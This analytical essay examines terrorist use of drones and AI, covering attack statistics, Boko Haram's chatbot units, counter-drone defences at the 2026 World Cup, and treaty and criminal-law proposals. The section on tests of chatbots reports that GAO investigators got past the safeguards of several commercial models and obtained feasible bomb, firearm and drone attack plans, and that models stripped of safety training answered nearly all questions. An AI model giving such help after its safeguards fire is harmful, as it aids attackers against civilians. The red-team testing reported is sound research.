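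Mexican cartels have used drones far more often. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels mostly drop small bombs on rivals, soldiers and villages, and many villagers have fled. These figures count attacks, not deaths, so they show how quickly drone use spread but not how much harm it did.

HTS, the Islamist group that took Damascus in December 2024, had been producing its own drones since 2019. According to reporting that Kempkey and colleagues cite, Ukraine sent the group about 150 FPV drones and about 20 experienced operators, but this help played only a modest role. The offensive lasted less than two weeks, mainly because the government's army collapsed.

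Armed groups now tend to use drones alongside men with guns, as ISWAP did in its October 2025 attacks. Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that the group struck four Nigerian army positions at the same time. The Nigerian soldiers eventually drove the attackers back, killing 50 of them and losing five of their own. Ware described terrorists with autonomous drones as "essentially invulnerable", but a group that sends its fighters in behind the drones gives up most of that protection. John Sunday Ojo, a researcher Solano quotes, expects remote warfare in which terrorists will no longer have to struggle to get what they want, but ISWAP had clearly not reached that point.

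Drone attacks in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, increased suddenly. Solano cites a Moroccan think tank's count of more than 30 between September 2023 and June 2025, with 82% of them in the last four months. That is about 25 attacks in four months, after about six in the previous year and a half. One of them was part of an assault on a Malian army base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100 soldiers. Many fighters also stormed the base on the ground, and nobody has published a figure for how many soldiers the drones killed, so it is unclear whether the attack supports Russell's idea that drones might push the toll of an atrocity from two figures to three.

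Colombian rebels have been copying tactics from the war in Ukraine, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which is also the source for the 77 attacks in the table. The rebels include dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016, and a rival group called the ELN. In August 2025, FARC dissidents attacked a police helicopter, reportedly with a drone, killing 13 police officers. On the same day, a truck bomb killed seven people in the city of Cali. The helicopter attack killed more people, but it needed a target that was full of people and close to the ground.

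Other groups have been slower to use armed drones. Solano writes that Al-Shabaab in Somalia still uses drones mainly for scouting, although in 2024 the authorities in Somalia's Puntland region intercepted five armed drones that the Houthis had sent to terrorists there.

Nobody has shown that any drone in the table chose its own target. The AI-generated list of key points above Solano's article includes the claim that terrorist groups are increasingly using autonomous drones, but no example of such an attack. Scharre predicted in 2018 that armed groups would attack with more drones, on a larger scale and with more autonomy. The number of drones rose within a few years, and the scale of attacks rose in some places. No increase in autonomy has been confirmed, unless one counts drones that fly to fixed coordinates, which were already in use when he made the prediction.

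### What most attackers still use

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. About 98% of the deaths were in countries with an armed conflict, where attacks kill 2.2 people on average, compared with 0.9 elsewhere.

In the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, explosives account for about half of all attacks from 1970 to 2017 and firearms for about a third. Armed groups were just taking up drones at the end of that period, so these shares provide a baseline for judging whether drones change which weapons groups use.

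Colombia, where armed groups often use drones, gives some idea of how far those habits have changed. Attacks of all kinds there rose by nearly 47% to 442 in 2025. That implies about 300 the year before and about 740 over the two years. If the 77 drone attacks are included in that two-year total, they make up roughly one attack in ten. The institute doesn't give a separate death toll for drone attacks.

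Terrorism statistics can also miss drone attacks entirely. The institute has recorded no terrorism deaths in Mexico since 2018, presumably because it treats cartel violence as ordinary crime. Its figures therefore leave out the cartels' drone campaign, one of the largest by any non-state group.

Countries at peace look quite different. Terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025, nearly four times as many as in 2024. Six attacks that the institute mentions killed 36 of them.

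| Attack in 2025 | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hanukkah celebration, Bondi Beach, Sydney | Guns | 15 |
| New Orleans | Truck | 14 |
| Protest rally, Munich | Car | 2 |
| Israeli embassy staff, Washington | Gun | 2 |
| Synagogue, Manchester | Car and knife | 2 |
| Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist in the US | Rifle | 1 |

Guns caused 18 of these deaths and vehicles caused 16, and an attack with a car and a knife caused two more. Only one of the deaths was the assassination of a well-known political figure, the kind of killing for which Aguirre and others expect autonomous drones to be most useful. The gunman used a rifle from a rooftop, and police had a suspect in custody within two days.

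Attackers in the European Union use fire more than any other weapon. Kempkey and colleagues cite 2024 figures from the police agency Europol that include 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. Many of the attackers evidently chose whatever was easiest to get.

### Why groups keep to weapons they know

For a small cell in a peaceful country, a new weapon is riskier than a truck, which needs no testing. The cell can't easily test a weapon in secret, and it will probably get only one attempt, because a failure usually ends in prison. An insurgency can fail many times and keep fighting, and most of the groups that have taken up drones held territory or at least had somewhere safe to practise. Even the plotters against Maduro are said to have trained on a farm across the border in Colombia.

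Working alone also favours simple weapons. Lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and were three times more likely to succeed than groups of two or more. This supports the sceptics' view that every extra person raises the risk of discovery. Autonomy could in theory help lone attackers, since software might do the work of several accomplices. But they would have to find a seller, and asking around for an autonomous weapon could easily lead them to an undercover police officer.

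Kempkey and colleagues describe the case of Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who went to Ukraine and offered a soldier €16,000 for rifles, rocket launchers and explosives to use in 15 attacks in France. The soldier told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in 2016. Although he had money and was in a war zone, he could not find a safe seller.

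The institute's figures on young people only partly support Fishman's concern about less capable attackers. Children and teenagers now account for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America, so there is a large pool of inexperienced would-be attackers. But between 2022 and 2025, police and intelligence services stopped 97% of the plots that involved a minor, compared with 68% of those by adults only. The institute says that young people plan less well, and an autonomous drone would not help a teenager who had already revealed the attack by boasting about it online.

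Armed groups do adopt new weapons once someone else has shown that they work. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka refined the use of suicide belts, and Kempkey and colleagues note that groups elsewhere later adopted similar tactics. Drones seem to have spread in much the same way, first through Islamic State's videos and then through the war in Ukraine. The Pakistani Taliban now film their own drone attacks and share the footage. If armies start to use autonomous drones routinely and successfully, armed groups will probably want them too. Armed groups may not have used them in attacks so far simply because autonomous drones were only recently shown to work.

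### Whether drones replaced other attacks

The hundreds of drone attacks by cartels and insurgents added little harm if they only replaced mortar attacks. None of the counts shows what the attackers would have done without drones, but some figures narrow the possibilities.

In Colombia the number of attacks rose by about 140 between 2024 and 2025. Even if all 77 drone attacks took place in 2025 and none replaced an attack with another weapon, they would explain only a little over half of the rise. So other attacks increased too, and armed groups don't seem to have given up their old weapons, though they might have used them even more if they had not had drones. The institute blames the rise on a failed peace initiative, during which the groups used ceasefires to expand.

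Mexico had more than 30,000 homicides in each year from 2020 to 2023, roughly seven in ten of them committed with guns. The total fell slightly while drone attacks rose from 5 a year to hundreds, which rules out a very large rise in killing caused by drones. A few hundred extra deaths would be too few to notice in a total of that size, and homicide counts don't include other harm, such as villagers losing their homes.

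Total deaths can be a misleading guide to the effect of drones. In Burkina Faso, deaths from terrorism fell by 45% in 2025, from 1,532 to 846, even though drone attacks in the Sahel rose sharply that year. Drones did not cause the fall. According to the institute, jihadist groups there had turned to economic blockades and to winning over the population of areas they had captured.

In many of these attacks, a group that was going to storm a base anyway sends drones in first. Hamas did this on 7 October 2023, when its drones damaged observation towers on the border before gunmen crossed it. Drones used this way don't replace an older attack or add a new one, but they could make the assault more likely to succeed. Ojo thinks several of ISWAP's recent attacks succeeded because of drones. Drones don't guarantee success, though, as the attacks that Nigerian troops beat back in October 2025 show.

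Researchers could get a better answer by comparing districts where a group has started using drones with similar districts where it has not. If mortar and bomb attacks fell by about as much as drone attacks rose, the group was replacing those weapons with drones. If mortar and bomb attacks stayed level and deaths rose, drones added to the harm. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that groups send drones first to places where fighting is already getting worse.

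### Boko Haram's use of AI

The best evidence of an armed group using AI concerns chatbots rather than drones. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement from which ISWAP split. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 people. They described using ordinary commercial chatbots to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, work on explosive devices, plan operations and review them afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions had set up special units for this. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or to the unit and got answers back. Foreign jihadists came to the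 camps to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session.

Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions that some of the questions asked for advice on explosives delivered by drones. The software advised the people who prepared the weapon, but a person still flew the drone, unlike in *Slaughterbots*.

Former members credited AI with making their explosives more powerful and teaching them to fight in smaller, better-coordinated units. But Juelich does not measure how much better the group became, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. Armies have long known that small units can take fewer losses than a massed charge, and an experienced officer could have told the group this.

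Former fighters may also exaggerate in interviews, or blame a machine for their own decisions. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, while HSToday dates the foreign training sessions to between 2023 and 2025. Some of what they described may therefore be second-hand. Still, 27 people from two rival factions gave broadly similar accounts, which makes it hard to dismiss the main finding that organised use of AI had become routine.

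This goes against what most specialists believed. Kempkey and colleagues cite a September 2025 assessment that terrorists' use of generative AI was still mostly improvised and experimental. The assessment also found no public case in which AI had supplied an ability that would have been hard to get another way. Juelich's interviews are strong evidence against the first claim but don't contradict the second.

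### Tests of the chatbots themselves

Two organisations have tried to find out what an attacker could get from these systems. In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as attackers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible information for an attack. Two of the plans involved homemade bombs, one involved firearms and one involved a drone. The systems' safeguards reacted each time, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them.

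None of the information was new, but each system assembled it in less than 12 hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months. The investigators checked the plans with experts but did not carry them out. They didn't report a comparison with people who had only a search engine. The test shows that chatbots can save an attacker a lot of research, but the effect on the number of attacks is unknown.

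Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a broader test on 27 AI models with almost 2,500 questions. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused completely in 57% of cases, and in about a tenth they answered at least in part but gave nothing very useful.

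AI models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or getting hold of firearms. This makes some sense, because explosives are harder to obtain and handle than knives, so advice could make more difference. However, two open models stripped of their safety training answered 89% and 100% of the questions, and nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it.

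Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or other mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though that doesn't establish that AI caused them. Kempkey and colleagues name cases from 2025 that include the New Orleans truck attack, a kind of attack that doesn't require a chatbot's advice, and they find little evidence that AI made that year's attacks more effective. DW mentions a 16-year-old in Finland who used ChatGPT to write a manifesto, but apparently not for help with the weapon, before stabbing classmates in May 2025.

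The November 2025 bombing in New Delhi is more worrying. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Many bombers have managed without such help, and it is still unclear whether this group would have.

### AI that helps with ordinary bombs

If chatbots make homemade bombs easier to make, autonomous weapons would add less risk, because attackers could do more harm with conventional weapons. In the invented example from the start, twenty attackers kill 32 people with autonomous drones and 24 with conventional weapons, so the drones add eight deaths. If a chatbot raised the success rate of the conventional attacks from 30% to 35%, those attacks would kill 28 people, and the drones would add only four deaths.

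| Success rate with conventional weapons | Success rate with autonomous drones | Deaths with conventional weapons | Deaths with drones | Added by drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 35% | 40% | 28 | 32 | 4 |
| 35% | 45% | 28 | 36 | 8 |

The second row would offer little reassurance, since four more people die even if nobody uses an autonomous drone. In the third row, the chatbot helps drone attackers just as much, and the added risk goes back to eight. That may be the more realistic case, because most armed drones also need an explosive, and advice about explosives would help with both weapons.

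Chatbots may also enable new attackers. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a bomb-making manual can't answer questions, and a human teacher might inform on the student. A chatbot can adapt its answers without anyone else learning of the plot, so it reduces both the skill an attacker needs and the danger of discovery. Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to lower these two obstacles and two others. But bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. An attacker still has to get the materials, build the device and put it in place without getting caught.

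Two other assessments are also cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which CSIS published in July, Subrahmanian (2026) argues that AI will not transform terrorism overnight. He expects it to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, but also to give the authorities better tools. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately raises the severity of more likely ones, such as planning an attack. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up over time. This might happen in Boko Haram's special units, for example, because a unit keeps what it has learned when a member dies or leaves.

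### Skills carried out of war zones

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars between or within smaller states make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. They separately judge the chance that attempts, success and severity will rise. Their terms come from a British government scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. The first judgement in each cell is for the near term and the second for when AI has advanced further.

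| Cause | More attempts | More success | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills carried out of war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI help with cooperation between groups | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |

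They have moderate confidence in the first two rows and low confidence in the third, for which there are no precedents.

The first row reflects Kempkey and colleagues' view that war teaches skills but doesn't create a new motive. Research on earlier wars partly supports this view. They cite a study by Thomas Hegghammer, which found that no more than one in nine Western jihadists who went to fight abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Plots that included these veterans were more likely to kill someone.

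The evidence on drones is weaker. Members of Latin American cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, and Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated the reports. But Mexican drone attacks had already multiplied before then, so the cartels must have learned most of what they needed somewhere else, perhaps by practising. HTS also had five years of its own experience with drones before any Ukrainian help arrived. Armed groups seem able to teach themselves to use piloted drones, and a war elsewhere may only help them learn faster.

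Kempkey and colleagues had seen no sign by August 2026 that AI itself was spreading along these routes, but Juelich's findings suggest that it has begun to. She found that foreign jihadists were teaching Nigerian commanders to use AI by 2023, and HSToday reports her view that such knowledge now moves between groups in the same way as weapons skills and knowledge of drones. The trainers provided practical instruction, laptops and help with accounts. HSToday's report on the training doesn't mention software that lets drones coordinate a strike. Kempkey and colleagues think attacks could become much deadlier if that ability spread from war zones to armed groups, even if an operator still chose the target.

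## Whether defences and laws can offset the change

If coordinated drones spread from war zones to armed groups, the harm they cause will depend partly on what governments have done by then. Defences can cancel the added risk without stopping every drone, as long as they make drones no deadlier than the weapons the same people would have used instead.

In the invented example from the start, eight of twenty attacks with autonomous drones succeed and kill 32 people, while conventional weapons would have killed 24. Defences that stopped two of those eight attacks would remove the difference. But if ten of the attackers would not have attacked without drones, conventional weapons would have killed 12 people, and defences would have to stop five of the eight attacks to remove the difference.

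### Controls on the ground and in the air

Gun laws mostly work by checking the buyer. People in most European countries need a licence to own a gun, and American dealers have to run a background check. Drone rules rarely require a check on whether the buyer is dangerous. Owners in the United States and the European Union have to register all but the lightest drones. Registration helps police trace a careless pilot but doesn't stop a would-be killer from buying a drone.

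Governments could require a licence for every drone purchase, but this would inconvenience millions of photographers, farmers and hobbyists. The Atlantic Council considers regulation difficult because the technology isn't inherently dangerous and shares many components with household goods. Software that keeps drones out of restricted airspace, or warns the pilot, mainly helps people who want to obey the rules.

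The main international agreement on missile exports covers large, long-range drones but mostly excludes small ones. Simmons-Edler and Badman, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML, think restrictions on hardware and software are unlikely to help, since autonomous weapons need neither large AI models nor data centres. They point out that Russia fields many such weapons despite heavy sanctions. A small group might find the same restrictions harder to get around, since it lacks Russia's factories and state support, but it also needs far fewer components.

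A drone can also fly over bag searches, vehicle barriers and guarded gates, which are some of the best protection against guns and bombs. Other existing controls still apply, because somebody has to obtain the weapon and prepare the attack before launch.

| Control | Effect on guns, mortars and bombs | Effect on armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and buyer checks | Strong in most of Europe, weaker in the US | Little for consumer drones |
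| Precursor rules | Make homemade bombs slower and riskier to prepare | The same, unless the drone comes with a warhead |
| Guarded military stocks | Keep mortars and shells scarce outside war zones | The same for military drones, none for consumer ones |
| Searches, gates and vehicle barriers | Keep attackers away from crowds and officials | Little |
| Tips, informants and police work | Stop many plots | The same |
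| Detection, jamming and interceptors | Armies stop some shells and rockets | The main new protection |
| Walls, roofs and nets | Limit the damage from some attacks | The same |

Guarding military stocks may become the most important of the old controls, because it is what mainly keeps a terrorist group from getting thousands of finished weapons. It does not stop someone from converting a consumer drone.

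A case from June 2026 shows that ordinary police work can still help against planned drone attacks. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* announced charges over an alleged plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones and gunmen. According to Daily Planet DC (2026), the case began when a worried mother called the police about her son. *5 charged in plot to attack Trump's UFC event, DOJ says* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that the FBI learned of the plot four days before the event.

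According to DroneXL (2026), the court papers describe guns and marked-up maps but no confirmed explosive drones, and the group was far smaller than its plan required. These are allegations, and the group might have got further without the arrests. Still, the men seem to have found guns easier to get than armed drones, and the authorities stopped them without having to bring down any drones. Autonomy could make plots harder to stop this way by reducing the number of accomplices who might talk, though a lone attacker's family can also notice that something is wrong.

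### What the World Cup's defences cost

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone in the United States. Stadiums and other venues had asked them for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026). A new law then gave trained state and local officers the same power (White House, 2025).

The men's football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first big test of the new arrangements. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, awarded $250 million for counter-drone equipment to the 11 American host states and the Washington region. A Pentagon task force committed another $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Getting Federal Funding to Fight Drones* (2026). Together that is about $4.5 million for each of the 78 matches in the United States.

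The real cost of protecting a match was probably lower, because the equipment will last for years and some of it was for celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. But the $4.5 million leaves out the cost of most of the staff. The host cities also received $625 million for security against drones and many other threats.

The money bought several kinds of equipment. Daily Sabah's *US boosts counter-drone defenses ahead of 2026 FIFA World Cup* lists radar, radio detection, optical sensors, jamming, lasers and high-powered microwaves among the available technologies. They are harder to use in a stadium than on a battlefield, because debris can fall on the crowd and jamming can disrupt phones and emergency radios. CSIS reports that organisers therefore preferred systems that catch a drone in a net or make it land.

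A White House official said that every World Cup match in the country had counter-drone technology, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026) presents it as a success that the authorities detected almost 1,600 drones around the stadiums and seized more than 700. Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (2026) reports that the tournament passed without security issues, although a 76-day shutdown of the responsible department had delayed the grants and made preparations rather chaotic.

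Most of the 700 pilots were no threat. Ana Healander, co-founder of a company that ran part of Kansas City's system, said in The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) that most pilots there had not checked whether they were allowed to fly. "Genuinely unauthorized, high-risk activity was a small slice of the total," she said. Her company would gain from exaggerating the danger, so her account is fairly credible.

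The tournament therefore showed that the authorities can find and remove hundreds of stray drones. That ability is useful, since the US National Football League counted 2,845 drone incidents in 2023, up from about a dozen in the 2017 season. The tournament is much weaker evidence that the authorities could stop a planned attack, because the defences had faced only hobbyists when CSIS assessed them mid-tournament.

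Permanent protection would have to cover many more places. Kansas City's system cost $11.4 million in federal money and linked 17 agencies. At that price, the $500 million that Congress has provided for such grants would equip about 44 cities, and would mainly protect selected sites within them. FEMA still has half of the money to distribute, mostly to states that hosted no matches. CSIS notes that the equipment grants to the host cities run until September 2028 and do not cover upkeep after that. About 60 state and local officers had completed the FBI's training in time for the tournament, and more want to attend than the school can take.

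Most of this spending would make sense even without autonomous weapons, because piloted drones can attack a stadium too. Autonomy mainly changes which defences are worth buying. Jamming is less effective against a drone that needs no link to a pilot, so a country that expects autonomous drones should spend a larger share of its money on detection, interceptors and physical protection.

### Chicken wire and the Blitz

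Scharre was confident in a range of countermeasures, not only chicken wire. In October 2017, two months before he criticised *Slaughterbots*, he welcomed American experiments with "shooting them down, jamming them or frying their electronics", as CNAS (2017) reports. Russell and colleagues answered a slightly different claim, because they were writing about defences that cover a wide area, and chicken wire, though cheap, does not. In the passage that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* reproduces, they doubt that anyone should have complete confidence in governments or companies to develop "cheap, effective, wide-area defenses" within a short time.

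The comparison with the Blitz is less one-sided than it looks, because a country can fail to stop the attackers and still prevent many of the deaths. The countermeasures were only 1.5% effective, yet the Blitz killed about 43,000 people in more than eight months, far fewer than the 600,000 that British planners in 1937 had expected 60 days of bombing to kill. The planners had overestimated how many people each bomb would kill, and the British also had shelters, blackouts and evacuations.

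Defenders in the same war also did better when they had more time. In the summer of 1944 Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft, at southern England. In the first week after the British moved guns to the coast, the guns shot down 17% of the V-1s that came within range. By the last week of August, better radar and shells that exploded near their target had raised this to 74%. The V-1s still killed about 6,000 people. They also flew straight, which made them easier to hit than a small drone would be, and the improvement took the full effort of two large countries at war.

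Progress against drones since 2017 has been uneven. An article in War on the Rocks from about 2015 called lasers and rail guns, which use electricity to fire projectiles, appealing defences against swarms because each shot costs much less than a missile. The US Navy stopped developing its rail gun in 2021, and only small numbers of lasers have entered service. But Ukraine has learned to shoot down most of the larger drones that Russia sends. CSIS describes a recent attack in which Ukrainian air defences downed more than three quarters of these drones, and it credits experienced crews more than the hardware.

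American cities have no such crews. The secretary of homeland security told Congress in June 2026 that "everybody's a little behind" on counter-drone measures. CNAS (2025) warned that even the Pentagon's tests of new equipment create false confidence, because they often use unrealistic imitations of enemy drones.

So far Scharre looks right about places that somebody has the money and time to protect, such as a stadium on match day, and Russell and colleagues look right about everywhere else. More than eight years after the film, no city at peace seems to have the cheap, wide-area defence they doubted would come. This matters most for the mass-killing argument, because an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible has many places to choose from, while one who wants to kill a president has to go where the president is, which is usually somewhere well protected.

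### What a ban could reach

No terrorist group would sign or obey a treaty against autonomous weapons, so a treaty could make terrorist attacks harder only by reducing the number of weapons that states produce and might lose. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the more of these weapons exist, the more likely it is that large quantities end up with someone "inclined to wreak havoc". The critic who debated Aguirre replied that such people could adapt civilian drones regardless of what armies do.

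Each side is right about a different kind of weapon. RUSI divides autonomous weapons into three categories. A "minimum viable product" is a crude weapon made at home or from commercial technology. "Military off-the-shelf" weapons are finished products that companies sell to armies. "Boutique" weapons are extremely expensive systems that a few states develop for special purposes, such as breaking through an enemy's strategic defences.

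| RUSI's category | Likelihood of spread | Impact if it spreads | What a ban could do about terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Highest, above all to non-state groups | Medium; often fragile, more serious in large numbers | Very little |
| Military off-the-shelf | High | Higher, especially in large numbers | Reduce the supply that could leak |
| Boutique | Low beyond the richest states | Very high | Very little, since terrorists couldn't run them |

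The last column follows fairly directly from the other two, but it is not RUSI's. The critic's argument applies to homemade weapons, which no treaty between states can prevent. Russell and colleagues worry about attacks with many thousands of drones. Those attacks would need factory-made weapons, and a ban could stop the factories. RUSI wrote mainly about the danger to Western armed forces, so its impact ratings may be too low for a crude weapon used in a crowd of civilians.

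Landmines are a rough precedent. After most countries banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, legal trade in them almost ceased for more than two decades. But armed groups make their own, and in several recent years these improvised mines have caused more casualties than factory-made ones. The ban has also weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States, which never joined, supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus have since left the treaty.

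An autonomous drone is much harder to make than a mine, so a ban on factory-made ones might hold armed groups back more than a ban on mines does. However, drones, unlike mines, are sold to the public. A ban on autonomy would also leave armies free to buy millions of piloted drones, many with warheads. If an armed group got hold of some of the armed ones, it would lack only the software, which Russell himself thinks nobody can stop from spreading. This is the most serious problem with the argument for a ban, at least for terrorism.

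A treaty limiting all small anti-personnel drones would cover more weapons, but armies now depend on them and would probably not agree. RUSI considers even an outright ban on autonomous weapons unlikely, because states have struggled to define them, much of the technology has civilian uses, and armed forces see large advantages in having it. RUSI expects more from rules on particular uses. Such rules could protect civilians from armies, but requiring a soldier to approve each target would not stop the weapons from being produced or restrain a group that steals them.

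### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have not yet agreed on any such rules. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing them. They have two years to draft the rules and have left open whether these will be legally binding.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

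ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to continue discussions, after seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but conceded that people could see it negatively.

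Some observers and former officers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s. But a treaty without the main producers would do much less to prevent leaks, because their weapons are the most likely to exist in large numbers. It might still discourage production by making the weapons disreputable, as the landmine treaty did for a while.

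Even a binding treaty would probably come too late to affect the next few years. Negotiators have until late 2028 to produce a text, and governments would then have to ratify it. Fishman expects terrorists to attack with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons before then or not long after.

### Fishman's proposals for criminal law

Fishman would regulate how people use AI models and leave alone how companies train them. He is mainly concerned with fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training for a particular purpose. He wants the US Congress to state in law that:

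- deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence constitutes premeditation
- doing it for a designated foreign terrorist organisation is material support for terrorism
- using a model to select victims by a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, can bring hate crime charges and longer sentences

He does not want these laws to make the developers of the original models more liable. This protects useful research, and also the kind of companies that buy his firm's services.

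Longer sentences would probably deter few attackers, since people who plan a massacre already face life in prison or death. The rule on material support looks more useful because prosecutors could apply it before anyone has attacked, much as police can act on a suspicious order for explosive precursors. However, the law on material support is already broad, and Fishman presents his proposal as a clarification. The proposal also would not cover a lone attacker with no link to a designated group.

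Police would still have to find out that somebody had adapted a model, and open models can run on a private computer without anyone watching. Downloading a model also usually involves no seller who might report it, unlike buying explosives or a gun. Fishman wants companies that host open models for customers to employ analysts who look for signs of abuse, as the leading AI companies do. He admits that this won't stop terrorists who run models on their own equipment, though it may slow them down.

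He therefore also wants likely targets to prepare with electronic countermeasures and "subtle physical barriers". That advice is useful whether or not Congress changes the law, and most of it would also help against piloted drones.

### Signs that controls work

A year without an attack at a protected stadium is weak evidence that its defences work, because drone attacks on civilians in peaceful countries are so rare. If, to use an invented figure, one site in a thousand faced an attack each year, there would be about a 90% chance that none of a hundred undefended sites would be attacked that year.

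Realistic tests would be more informative. An independent laboratory could fly unarmed drones at protected sites without telling the crews when, some piloted remotely and some autonomous, and publish only the overall results. If the crews stopped far fewer of the autonomous drones, the gap would show how much of the recent spending autonomy could make obsolete. If FEMA's remaining grants equip some states a year before others, researchers could also compare how many stray drones each group finds and how quickly it removes them. That would measure how well the states handle routine incidents, but not whether they could stop an attacker.

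The best way to judge whether a treaty worked would be to trace the autonomous drones that police and soldiers seize from armed groups. If it did work, factory-made drones would become rarer and more expensive, while homemade ones might be just as common as before. If both kinds became more common, either the treaty would have failed to stop production or states outside it would be supplying the market.

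Prosecutors could test Fishman's proposals by recording how often police arrested someone for adapting a model before an attack, and what had alerted the police. If relatives or informants had usually alerted them, the new law would have helped to convict people whom the old methods had already found.
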